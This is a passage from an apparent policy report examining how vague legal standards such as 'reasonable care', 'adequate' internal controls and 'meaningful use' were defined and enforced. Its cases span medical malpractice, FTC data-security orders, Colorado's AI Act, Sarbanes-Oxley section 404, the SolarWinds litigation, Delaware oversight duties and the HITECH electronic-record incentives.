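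The institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose "restatements" of the law influence courts, finished one on medical malpractice in 2024. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the restatement adopts a reasonable-physician standard that custom informs but does not determine. Peters, who advised the drafters and strongly supports the change, describes the test as care that a doctor's peers regard as competent. The profession still supplies the standard, but doctors now have to say what colleagues ought to do, which may be more than most colleagues do. Peters concedes that an exact count of the states following each standard is almost impossible because many use conflicting language, and custom still decides cases in a good number of states.

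This tightening took most of a century to begin and then continued for decades. Peters finds the courts' reason simple, citing a 1981 decision by Wyoming's highest court that negligence is not excused merely because others are negligent in the same way. This reasoning is close to Hand's argument in *Hooper* and does not depend on practice having improved. Peters also defends the change on the grounds that medicine is now big business, whose financial interests often conflict with those of patients, and that custom is hard to prove.

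### The average and the ideal

Jurors usually decide whether care was reasonable, so the ordinary meaning of the word affects the outcome. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) tested whether people equate "reasonable" with the average or the ideal. In one experiment, 48 people recruited online gave the reasonable amount of 20 things, such as hours of television a day or lies told a week. Another 59 did the same while imagining themselves on a jury. Tobia compared both sets of answers with existing estimates of the average and the ideal. Each of a further 217 people gave either the average, the ideal, the reasonable or the "legally reasonable" figure for 13 quantities of the kind that come up in legal disputes.

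| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Interest rate on a loan | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 12.8% | 22.2% | 18.5% |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 30.9 |

The mean "legally reasonable" answer fell between the average and the ideal for 18 of the 20 everyday items and 11 of the 13 legal ones. But without the legal framing, people put the reasonable share of profits for car safety at 31.6%, well above the ideal that others named.

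These answers suggest that drift would be slower than the model earlier in the report implied, and that it would stop. In the car example, the legally reasonable figure lies about 60% of the way from the average to the ideal. If that proportion held as practice changed, a fall in average spending from 12.8% to 8.8% would lower the reasonable figure by only 1.6 points. If car makers always spent 60% of what jurors thought reasonable, the reasonable figure would settle at about 17.5%, because it would still depend partly on the ideal. If they always spent the full reasonable amount, both the average and the reasonable figure would rise until they reached the ideal.

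This calculation assumes that the ideal stays fixed, which may be wrong if people lower their hopes after years of poor service. The "average" is also only what people believe others do. Jurors who know nothing about how banks review loans would have to guess, and might guess too high. Tobia's participants answered alone, without evidence or a judge's instructions, so the numbers are at most a rough guide to what a jury would do.

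Other experiments disagree about how much weight people give to common practice. In four experiments by Jaeger (2021), judgments of reasonableness consistently depended on what other people did and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. Jaeger's *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* reports five later experiments, in which 1,046 participants read simple negligence cases with full information about B, P and L. Participants did find a defendant's conduct more unreasonable when B was less than PL, but they also reacted to the size of the risk itself, above all its probability, even after they were told what the cost-benefit analysis recommended. Tobia's *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (2026) concludes from the newer studies that the ordinary idea of reasonableness mixes what people do with what they should do. Jurors who react mainly to probability may let an organisation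 skip a precaution against a rare disaster, even though the formula would require it.

### "Reasonable" data security

No general federal statute in the United States specifies how companies must protect personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, filled the gap by treating poor security as an unfair practice. In 1994 Congress had defined an unfair practice as one that causes substantial injury which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which is not outweighed by benefits, a test close to Hand's formula. By early 2014 the FTC had reached 50 data-security settlements. Because the companies settled, judges seldom ruled on what counted as reasonable security, and lawyers inferred it from the FTC's complaints and orders.

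Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment-card details of more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham challenged the FTC's case against it, arguing that the agency had never told companies which measures the law required. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that the company was entitled to fair notice only of the statute's cost-benefit test. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had used no firewall at all at critical points, and the court thought a company hacked for the third time could hardly be surprised that its security might fail that test. Because this was a clear case in Hart's sense, the ruling gave little guidance on doubtful ones.

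LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, had more success. An employee had installed music-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with the details of about 9,300 patients. In 2016 the FTC ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect the data and to have outside assessors check it every two years for 20 years. The federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the order in 2018. It assumed that LabMD's negligence counted as an unfair practice, but held that the order was unenforceable because it neither prohibited any specific act nor explained what a reasonable programme contained. The judges imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD lacked a particular safeguard, with experts disagreeing about whether it was necessary. A judge who sided with the FTC would in effect be adding a term to the order, and after a few such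 hearings would be running the company's computer security.

After LabMD won by objecting to vagueness, the FTC gave other companies stricter orders. The head of its consumer-protection bureau announced in 2020 that seven orders from the previous year had named specific safeguards, such as staff training, access controls, patching and encryption. The new orders also required more evidence from outside assessors and yearly certification by senior managers. In 2021 the FTC rewrote its rule for mortgage brokers, payday lenders and other financial firms that are not banks. The old rule had asked for appropriate safeguards in general terms, while the new one required encryption, multi-factor authentication and, for firms that do not monitor their systems continuously, yearly penetration tests. The meaning of "reasonable" became stricter because judges insisted on orders they could enforce, and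 because the agency could update its requirements as attacks changed.

Some states instead rewarded firms for following a technical standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a type of law called a safe harbour, gives a company a defence against negligence claims after a data breach if it has a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, and the ISO 27000 series of international standards. Utah's similar 2021 law denies the defence to a company that knew of the threat behind the breach and failed to act in time. Connecticut protects companies that follow a framework from punitive damages only, and not if they were grossly negligent.

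A safe harbour ties the meaning of reasonable care to a committee's document, so the average firm's habits matter less than they did for doctors. Ohio companies have a year to catch up when the framework's publisher revises it, so the requirement can rise without a new statute. The weak point is the phrase "reasonably conforms", because NIST's framework mostly describes outcomes to aim for and sets few thresholds. Someone still has to judge whether a programme is good enough, and a company's records of its programme are the easiest evidence to produce. Ohio requires a company to follow its programme as well as write it. A patient whose data leaked could try to prove that the company did not follow it, but that will usually take expert witnesses and access to the company's internal files.

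### Colorado's vanished duty

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required those who built or used AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination". A lender that used such a system had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact every year, notify applicants, explain refusals and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The act also contained a safe harbour. If the lender took the steps listed in the act, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the state's attorney general showed otherwise. European product law has a similar presumption of conformity. The invented bank whose reviewers had 2.8 minutes per refusal could probably have claimed the Colorado presumption, since the list set no minimum time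 for human review.

No court ever applied these provisions. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators could not agree on changes in 2025 and only postponed the act to June 2026. Technology companies had warned that the act's costs would drive business out of the state, while consumer advocates wanted more regulation, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the act with the support of the US Department of Justice, and a federal court stayed enforcement in April 2026, as Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026) reports. A working group that the governor had set up proposed a replacement in March, and the legislature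 adopted it almost word for word. Polis signed it as SB 26-189 on May 14.

Colorado's replacement AI law has no duty of reasonable care. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) counts the duty among the "vague standards" that legislators removed to simplify compliance. The new law also drops the yearly impact assessments. It requires notices, records and certain consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a date that Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave on November 20.

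PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the new law shifts attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is partly fair, because a refused applicant gains little from an impact assessment in a company's files and may gain more from an explanation and a chance to appeal. But the 2024 act also required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained, and few applicants can see from their own refusal that a system treats a whole group worse. Other discrimination laws still apply, but they do not require companies to check their systems every year. The new law is looser on this point because companies persuaded legislators and the governor to remove the duty before anyone had to comply with it, not because of industry practice.

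The phrase "reasonable care" may return despite the repeal. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using AI governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care, partly to manage their legal risks. Negligence law still applies after the repeal of the 2024 act, and a court deciding whether a company took care with an automated decision may well look at what other companies do.

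The dispute is now over the scope of the new law. In October 2026 the attorney general's office published interim draft rules that include a presumption about when a tool "materially influences" a decision. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, wants that presumption narrowed, while EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations have asked for stronger rules. The office has said it will first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this statement binds nobody and leaves "egregious" undefined. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or else for staged deadlines that start with the highest-impact obligations, such as "meaningful human review".

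## "Adequate" internal controls in company accounts

Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States have a vague duty to keep "adequate" internal controls over their accounts. An internal control is an arrangement that prevents or catches errors and theft, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment cannot also send it. At the larger companies, an auditor checks these controls every year. Courts review precautions in negligence cases far less often, because a case arises only after something has gone wrong, and a court may not consider the same precaution again for decades.

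### "Reasonable assurances"

The duty grew out of the Watergate scandal. From 1973 prosecutors uncovered illegal political donations by companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises public companies, then found hidden payments at home and abroad. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which bans bribes to foreign officials and requires companies to keep "internal accounting controls" that give "reasonable assurances" on four points. Employees must carry out transactions only as managers have authorised, and record them well enough for the company to prepare its accounts. They may have access to assets only with managers' permission, and someone must compare the records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals.

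Congress took this wording from an auditing standard, as the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) explains. Accountants had written it for auditors, who needed to know how far they could rely on a client's own controls because they had moved from checking transactions in detail to testing samples. Congress turned the auditors' test into a legal duty without specifying how much assurance was reasonable.

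SEC chairman Williams (1981) told accountants that the act did not require any particular system, and that the test was whether a system as a whole reasonably met the act's objectives. In a policy statement from the same month, summarised by Levine (1983), the SEC conceded that companies may have spent money on compliance systems more burdensome than sound management required. It added that reasonable assurance did not mean an ideal system.

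*SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments, Ltd.* (1983) was an easy case. The company, a dealer in rare coins and precious metals, gave every employee access to its stock and did not require them to record what they took. Vining, a federal judge in Georgia, ruled for the SEC but complained that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act set no specific standards for judging controls, so knowledgeable people could reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

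### From "adequate" to "no material weakness"

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires a company's managers to take responsibility for an "adequate internal control structure" and to assess each year whether it is effective. The company's outside auditor must then report on that assessment. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors. In its *Statement on Internal Control Standard*, the PCAOB conceded that companies large and small had too often ignored the older duty, and that the SEC frequently found inadequate controls when it charged a company with fraud. The yearly audit was supposed to find such weaknesses earlier.

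The SEC first proposed that managers measure their controls against a definition from the auditing literature, but several commenters objected that the definition gave managers no way to tell whether their controls were effective. The final rule of 2003 requires managers to use a recognised framework from a body that has consulted the public. The obvious candidate was a 1992 framework by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives had formed to study fraudulent reporting. The framework divides internal control into five components: the control environment (roughly, the attitude of the people at the top), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. The SEC did not make the framework compulsory, but nearly all American companies chose it.

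COSO's definition also covers efficient operations and compliance with the law. The SEC kept only the part about financial reporting, partly because companies had warned of the cost and because auditors had not traditionally tested the rest.

The framework gave companies a common vocabulary but no threshold for adequacy. The SEC supplied one with another auditors' term, "material weakness", meaning a flaw serious enough that a large error in the accounts could get through. Managers may not call their controls effective if they know of even one. Within a year of the rule, "adequate" had come to mean free of material weaknesses. The PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 2, whose text appears in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004), then defined a material weakness as a flaw that left "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement getting through.

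An older accounting rule sorts future events into probable, reasonably possible and remote, with "remote" meaning that the chance is slight. "More than remote" therefore meant reasonably possible or probable. According to the trade publication Compliance Week, companies and auditors read the phrase as a much lower threshold than the board had intended. In 2007 the board replaced it with "a reasonable possibility", which it defined by the same two categories. The threshold stayed the same, and the board changed the wording only so that people would read it less cautiously.

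### The cost of checking

Auditing Standard No. 2 prescribed the auditor's steps in detail. For every major class of transactions, it required a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows a transaction from its start until it appears in the accounts. Companies complained that auditors spent time on low-risk areas and chased arbitrary percentages of coverage, as Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *The New Order Of SOX Compliance* recounts. The PCAOB came to agree with part of this. In the replacement standard, *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), it conceded that auditors may have done some walkthroughs only to meet the requirement, without learning what a walkthrough is supposed to teach them. The board's detailed instructions had encouraged auditors to substitute the procedure for its purpose.

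Under the new standard, an auditor must understand where errors could enter the accounts, and may use a walkthrough or another method to do so. The board removed other compulsory steps because it feared a "checklist approach". Auditors may rely more on work by the company's staff and on what they learned in earlier years, and they no longer have to evaluate the managers' own assessment process. However, they must consider the risk of fraud earlier and more carefully. Smaller companies had lobbied for the change. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that companies kept asking for principles instead of detailed rules, then asked for bright-line rules because they feared liability.

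The SEC had badly underestimated the cost. In 2003 it forecast $91,000 a year per company, excluding the cost of the auditor's report (GAO, *Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2003). The SEC (2009) later surveyed finance executives about what companies actually paid and received 3,138 responses. These are its figures for companies that needed both the managers' assessment and the auditor's report.

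| Yearly cost per company | Before the 2007 change | After | Expected the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, average | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | $2.03 million |
| Total, median | $1.19 million | $1.04 million | $905,000 |
| Outside consultants and vendors, average | $438,000 | $311,000 | $222,000 |
| Auditor's fee for the control audit, median | $358,000 | $311,000 | $275,000 |

Companies also get better at compliance with practice, so costs might have fallen anyway. The study therefore compares companies at the same stage. Those in their second year of the full requirement paid significantly less after the change than second-year companies had paid before it. The survey found no clear drop for first-year companies, but Kinney and Shepardson, two accounting researchers cited in the study, found that a first control audit raised a company's audit fees by 91% on average in 2006 and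 by only 54% in 2007. The change very probably saved money, but the exact amounts are less certain because few companies recorded the hours their staff spent, and the SEC priced every reported hour at $121.

It is harder to say whether the saving weakened the checks. The SEC's staff interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other readers of company accounts, and most thought the benefits had not changed much. But such readers would be unlikely to know if auditors were missing more than before. The executives reported that after the change their companies tested slightly fewer controls and kept slightly more documentation. The SEC had issued its guidance partly to spare companies excessive testing and documentation, and it seems to have succeeded only with testing.

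### Weaknesses that nobody reported

When a company restates its accounts because a material weakness in its controls let an error through, it should have reported that weakness in the years when the accounts were wrong. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined such companies and found that only 32.4% had done so. The rest had declared their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported their weaknesses fell over the years, so a decline in the number of reported weaknesses was not good evidence that controls had improved.

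Larger companies and those that needed outside capital were less likely to report weaknesses in their controls. So were companies that paid their auditor more for other services, which fits the experiment on auditors whose clients no longer chose and paid them. Companies were more likely to report weaknesses when their auditor put in more effort.

Rice and Weber point out that their sample contains only companies that had to restate, and companies whose weaknesses never produced a known error may behave differently. A weakness is also easier to recognise after it has caused an error. Still, a hypothetical calculation shows how little an investor might learn from a clean report. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies have a material weakness, that 30 of those report it, and that no sound company reports one by mistake. Of the 970 clean reports, 900 are correct, or about 93%, but an investor who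 had read no reports would already have been 90% sure that a given company was sound. The 30 reports of a weakness are much more informative, because all of them are correct.

Companies that reported weak controls do not seem to have benefited from doing so. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, followed 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. According to the American Accounting Association, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not, although 314 of the 525 admitted to control weaknesses once they restated. The companies that had reported weaknesses beforehand were more likely to be sued and to lose managers and auditors. There was weaker evidence that they were also more likely to face SEC sanctions. Rice and colleagues suggest that a manager who has disclosed a weakness cannot later claim ignorance of it. Calfee and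 Craswell relied on penalties to make firms careful, but here the penalties gave firms a reason not to report weaknesses.

The PCAOB's inspections of auditors' files have produced similarly poor results. In December 2012 it reported on 309 audits it had inspected at eight large firms in 2010. In 46 of them, or 15%, the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion that the company's controls were effective. The share was 22% in the next year's inspections. The board picks audits partly because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate the problem across all audits. An auditor's lack of evidence also doesn't prove that the company's controls were bad. But the failures were more than technical, because in 39 of the 46 audits the auditor also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts themselves.

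One recurring fault involved controls in which a manager reviews figures. In October 2013 the board warned auditors that a signature on a review is little or no evidence that the review works. An auditor should find out what the manager compared, which differences led to questions, and how the manager resolved them. The invented bank's auditor, who checked only that the fields were filled, would have fallen well short of this. Companies soon protested that auditors were demanding far more proof of ordinary managerial reviews. The requirement had risen because inspectors had started to ask what work the signatures represented, although the act and the auditing standard had not changed.

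### Evidence that reporting improved

The law could have made company accounts more reliable even if most of the worst weaknesses went unreported, because preparing for an audit can lead a company to fix problems. In the SEC's 2009 survey, 73% of the executives who answered said that compliance had improved their internal controls, 49% that it had improved the quality of their financial reporting, and 48% that it helped them prevent or detect fraud. Most of those who weighed costs against benefits thought the costs were larger. Executives who resent a requirement have little reason to exaggerate its benefits, so their answers deserve some weight, but those answers are opinions about their own companies.

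SEC staff concluded in 2011 that reporting is more reliable when an auditor is involved, as Compliance Week reported. Because companies that need an audit of their controls are larger and differ in many other ways from those that do not, the economist Peter Iliev studied companies close to the $75 million threshold (the market value of shares in public hands) at which section 404 first applied. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, which lawmakers had wanted, but small companies lost market value on balance. The evidence therefore supports a moderate improvement, mostly in accuracy. Research links reported weaknesses to accounting errors more clearly than to deliberate manipulation.

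For smaller companies, the yearly outside check has largely disappeared. The SEC postponed it several times for companies below $75 million, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. In 2012 Congress gave many newly listed companies up to five years without it, and in 2020 the SEC also excused many companies with less than $100 million in revenue. Managers at most of these companies must still assess their own controls, but the audit has narrowed in scope, and cost was the reason each time. Pressure to relax the rules continues, and Cunningham (2025), a professor of corporate governance, testified to a House committee that wanted to know whether parts of the act had outlived their purpose or discouraged companies from going public.

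### Are passwords accounting controls?

In December 2020 SolarWinds, a Texas maker of network-management software, disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update it had sent to thousands of customers, including federal agencies. The SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Part of the case rested on the 1977 act. The SEC argued that source code and computer systems were SolarWinds' most critical assets, and that poor security had let outsiders reach them without managers' authorisation. The SEC had never before based an accounting-controls claim on cybersecurity, according to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*.

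The act's wording allows that reading, since it covers "access to assets" without saying which assets. Some companies chose not to contest it. In June 2024 the printing and marketing company R.R. Donnelley paid about $2 million to settle a similar claim over its response to a ransomware attack. Morrison (2024), in *Cyber*, recalls that two of the five commissioners dissented. For a few weeks the SEC's wider reading had some practical effect, though no judge had approved it.

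On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the SEC's claim that SolarWinds's cybersecurity failures violated the internal accounting controls provision, and dismissed most of the agency's other claims, according to Desai, Kernisky and Magee (2024), *Court in SolarWinds Case Blows Down SEC's Cyber Enforcement Authority*. Engelmayer held that the provision covers controls meant to ensure the "accuracy and completeness" of financial information, and that the act's history and purpose exclude cybersecurity controls.

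In the 1970s accountants distinguished "accounting controls", which mattered to an audit, from "administrative controls", which did not. Congress wrote the narrower phrase, "accounting controls", into the statute in 1977. Accountants dropped the distinction in 1988, and COSO's definition four years later was broad enough to include computer security. If the meaning of the duty simply followed professional practice, it would have widened too, but the judge interpreted it according to the statute's original purpose.

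A fraud claim about SolarWinds' public statements on its security survived. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the parties told the court on July 2, 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle, but no settlement followed. On November 20 the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case, asking only for a waiver of claims against the government in return. The agency's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes this as an exercise of its discretion that did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other trial judges are free to disagree with it.

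### What directors must watch

Auditors and the SEC look at the company's systems, but shareholders can also sue the directors for failing to oversee the company. They usually sue in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. The leading case is *Caremark* (1996), named after a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after federal investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen, approving a modest settlement of the shareholders' suit, wrote that directors must make sure a reporting system exists, but that they would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never trying to set one up. Allen thought this was possibly the hardest claim in corporate law for a shareholder to win.

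Delaware's supreme court adopted the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. In both cases shareholders have to show bad faith, partly because Delaware law lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith. A board could apparently meet the duty with a compliance department and an occasional report, and for more than a decade courts dismissed most such suits at the outset.

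*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. Its directors cited the company's safety manuals, regular government inspections, and safety reports to managers. The lower court dismissed the suit, but the supreme court reversed. Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote that the duty concerned the board's own conduct, and these arrangements showed only what managers did. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and managers had no instructions to bring safety problems to the directors. Managers had received warnings from inspectors for years, but the minutes showed no sign that directors heard of them. Strine reasoned that food safety was the central risk for a company that made only ice cream, and that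 a board that made no effort to monitor it could have acted in bad faith.

The wording of the test had not changed since 1996. Strine applied its modest requirement literally and refused to accept the company's general compliance with food regulations as a substitute. Many judges did roughly the opposite with grievance procedures in discrimination cases. The Blue Bell suit settled for $60 million in 2020. A year later a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the crashes of two 737 Max planes, and that suit settled for $237.5 million.

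SolarWinds' shareholders sued its directors over the same hack, but the court dismissed the suit in 2022. The board had made two committees responsible for cybersecurity. The shareholders alleged that neither had reported to the full board about it before the attack, but the court considered this poor oversight rather than bad faith. It also noted that the directors had not allowed the company to break any law, whereas Blue Bell's and Caremark's directors allegedly had.

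Shareholders usually build these cases from a company's internal records, which Delaware law lets them request before they sue. The Blue Bell plaintiffs relied mostly on what the minutes left out. Directors have since learned to put their company's central risks on the agenda and to record that they discussed them. In 2025 the legislature limited most requests to formal documents, including minutes and board papers, so a court will now seldom see the emails that might show whether the directors really discussed those risks.

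## "Meaningful use" of electronic health records

The US government used numbers to define "meaningful" in health care, which neither Congress nor the accountants ever did for "adequate" internal controls. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of the February 2009 economic stimulus, offered doctors and hospitals money for "meaningful use" of certified electronic health records. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, had to decide what doctors and hospitals must do to earn the money.

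According to CMS (2010), a doctor could collect up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare, the programme for older people. A hospital's payment started from $2 million, plus $200 for each discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th. CMS multiplied this total by Medicare's share of the hospital's patients and reduced the payment in each of the next three years. A hospital with 10,000 discharges a year and a Medicare share of 40% would have received about $1.5 million in the first year and $3.8 million over four. From 2015 Medicare paid less to doctors and hospitals that could not show meaningful use, and for doctors the cut grew from 1% to 3% by 2017. CMS therefore had to make a yes-or-no decision on thousands of applicants every year, and Kaplow's comparison favours a rule in that situation.

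### Turning the word into percentages

CMS planned three stages, in which doctors and hospitals would first record information in a structured form, then exchange it, and finally use it to improve patients' health. The act required the agency to seek more stringent measures over time. In Stage 1, which began in 2011, a doctor had to meet 15 compulsory objectives and five more from a list of ten, and a doctor who missed one could lose the whole year's payment. These are some of the compulsory objectives, from the Institute of Medicine's *Summary Overview of Meaningful Use Objectives* (2011).

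| Objective | What counted as meeting it |
|---|---|
| Keep an up-to-date list of each patient's diagnoses | More than 80% of patients have at least one entry |
| Record whether patients aged 13 or over smoke | More than 50% have an entry |
| Send prescriptions electronically (doctors only) | More than 40% of permissible prescriptions |
| Enter medication orders by computer | More than 30% of patients on medication have at least one such order |
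| Check for dangerous drug combinations and allergies | The check is switched on for the whole reporting period |
| Exchange clinical information with other providers | At least one test of the software's ability to do so |

A list with a single old entry counted as up to date. Many commenters on the draft pointed out such gaps. CMS replied in its final rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* (2010), that every measure fell short of its objective to some degree, but that achieving the measure "always equates" to achieving the objective. CMS thus openly substituted the measures for the objectives before any doctor had applied.

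CMS required providers to turn on the drug-safety check rather than meet a percentage because, it explained, entering an order leaves a record, whereas reading and considering a warning does not. The percentages therefore measured order entry, not attention to warnings. CMS also let any licensed health professional enter an order on the prescriber's behalf, though it conceded that this might reduce the opportunities for the software's warnings to influence the decision. It refused to let unlicensed staff enter orders because the warnings might then not reach anyone with clinical judgment.

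### One order or thirteen

Commenters asked CMS to replace percentages with simple counts, such as a fixed number of electronic prescriptions. CMS answered that a number within reach of a small practice would be trivial for a large one, which could use the software for a short time and then stop. It also rejected percentages calculated only from what doctors had entered in the software. A doctor who wrote 1,000 prescriptions, entered ten of them in the software and sent five electronically would have scored 50% by that method.

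The choice of denominator mattered more than the percentage. CMS first proposed that doctors enter 80% of all their orders by computer, and hospitals 10%. After complaints, it settled on the measure in the table, which counts patients instead of orders. Adams (2010) reported that the final rule eased several of the requirements providers had complained about, and that David Blumenthal, the government's coordinator for health technology, called the result "realistic but still ambitious".

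Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients on medication and writes 20 medication orders for each. Under Stage 1, it could meet the requirement by entering one order by computer for each of 301 patients, or 1.5% of its 20,000 orders. Stage 2, which began in 2014, required computer entry for more than 60% of medication orders, so the same hospital had to enter 12,001. The official threshold doubled from 30% to 60%, but the minimum number of electronic orders rose about fortyfold.

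Some commenters illustrated the same objection with a single patient who had 20 orders during a hospital stay. The new measure, they said, would require 13 of those orders to be entered by computer, where the old one had required one. In its Stage 2 rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Electronic Health Record Incentive Program--Stage 2* (2012), CMS replied that it had counted patients only because counting orders was burdensome, and had never meant to ask for less. CMS thought a doctor was highly unlikely to order one drug by computer and the next on paper during the same visit. If CMS was right, most hospitals were already doing far more than the minimum, and the real increase was much smaller than fortyfold.

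CMS had also learned to anticipate loopholes in its measures. An advisory committee had suggested requiring only one electronic radiology order, but the agency worried that a hospital might issue that order in a test environment and never put the function into use. It set separate 30% thresholds for radiology and laboratory orders. A percentage that combined these with prescriptions would have let a provider who wrote many prescriptions qualify without ever ordering a scan electronically.

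### Patients who did not log in

Other thresholds fell, including the Stage 2 requirement that more than 5% of a provider's patients view, download or send on their own records online. CMS had first proposed 10%, according to InformationWeek's *Meaningful Use Stage 2 Rules Finalized*. In April 2015, CMS (2015) proposed to replace 5% with one patient, and the final rule that October adopted the change. For a hospital with 10,000 patients in the reporting period, this cut the requirement from 501 patients to one. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2015) told its members that the figure would return to 5% in 2017, but in November 2016 CMS kept the one-patient threshold for hospitals, including in Stage 3, according to AONL's *CMS finalizes changes under Medicare EHR incentive program* (2016).

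The threshold for this measure was lowered after providers objected, though they still had to offer patients access. Their complaint was fair, since a hospital can give patients access but cannot make them log in. But of all the measures, this one came closest to measuring a result, even though providers had the least control over it. It was one of the few that showed whether anyone outside the hospital used the records, while most of the others counted what staff entered.

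CMS (2015) also dropped measures that it called "topped out", meaning that nearly everyone now met them, and reduced Stage 3 to eight objectives. It's hard to call this loosening, because an inspector learns very little from a measure that everybody passes. The agency estimated that the changes for 2015 to 2017 would save providers between $52.5 million and $68.6 million a year in reporting costs. But once CMS stopped requiring reports on the dropped measures, it would not notice if performance slipped.

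Provider organisations had pressed for the programme to be eased, and they continued after these concessions. The American Hospital Association called Stage 3 "too much too soon", and its figures from November 2015 showed that more than 60% of hospitals and about 90% of physicians had yet to report meeting earlier requirements. The American College of Physicians warned that many of its members could not possibly qualify in 2016, because they would have to report on a full year under a rule published only in autumn 2015. CMS later cut the 2016 reporting period to 90 days.

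### What the money bought

The payments succeeded in getting hospitals to adopt electronic records. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports that Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones, using data from 2008 to 2015. Among eligible hospitals, the share with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly gain rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

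Growth therefore sped up by 11 points a year in eligible hospitals and 3.2 in ineligible ones, a difference of 7.8 points. Over the five years of payments, that comes to 39 of the 71 points that eligible hospitals gained. This estimate assumes that growth would otherwise have sped up equally in both groups, which is uncertain because the ineligible hospitals were of different kinds and had barely begun to buy such systems. Still, a gap this wide is hard to explain without the payments.

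There is much less evidence that patients received better care. Adler-Milstein and Jha measured whether hospitals had the systems, and Jha said the hard part was now "using them to improve care", according to Fierce Healthcare's *HITECH Act was a driving force behind EHR adoption*. In Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), Adler-Milstein conceded that the programme might not yet feel like money well spent, but expected that it would in a decade. A direct test is difficult partly because few hospitals were left for comparison. By the end, 98% of US hospitals had taken part and received $21.8 billion.

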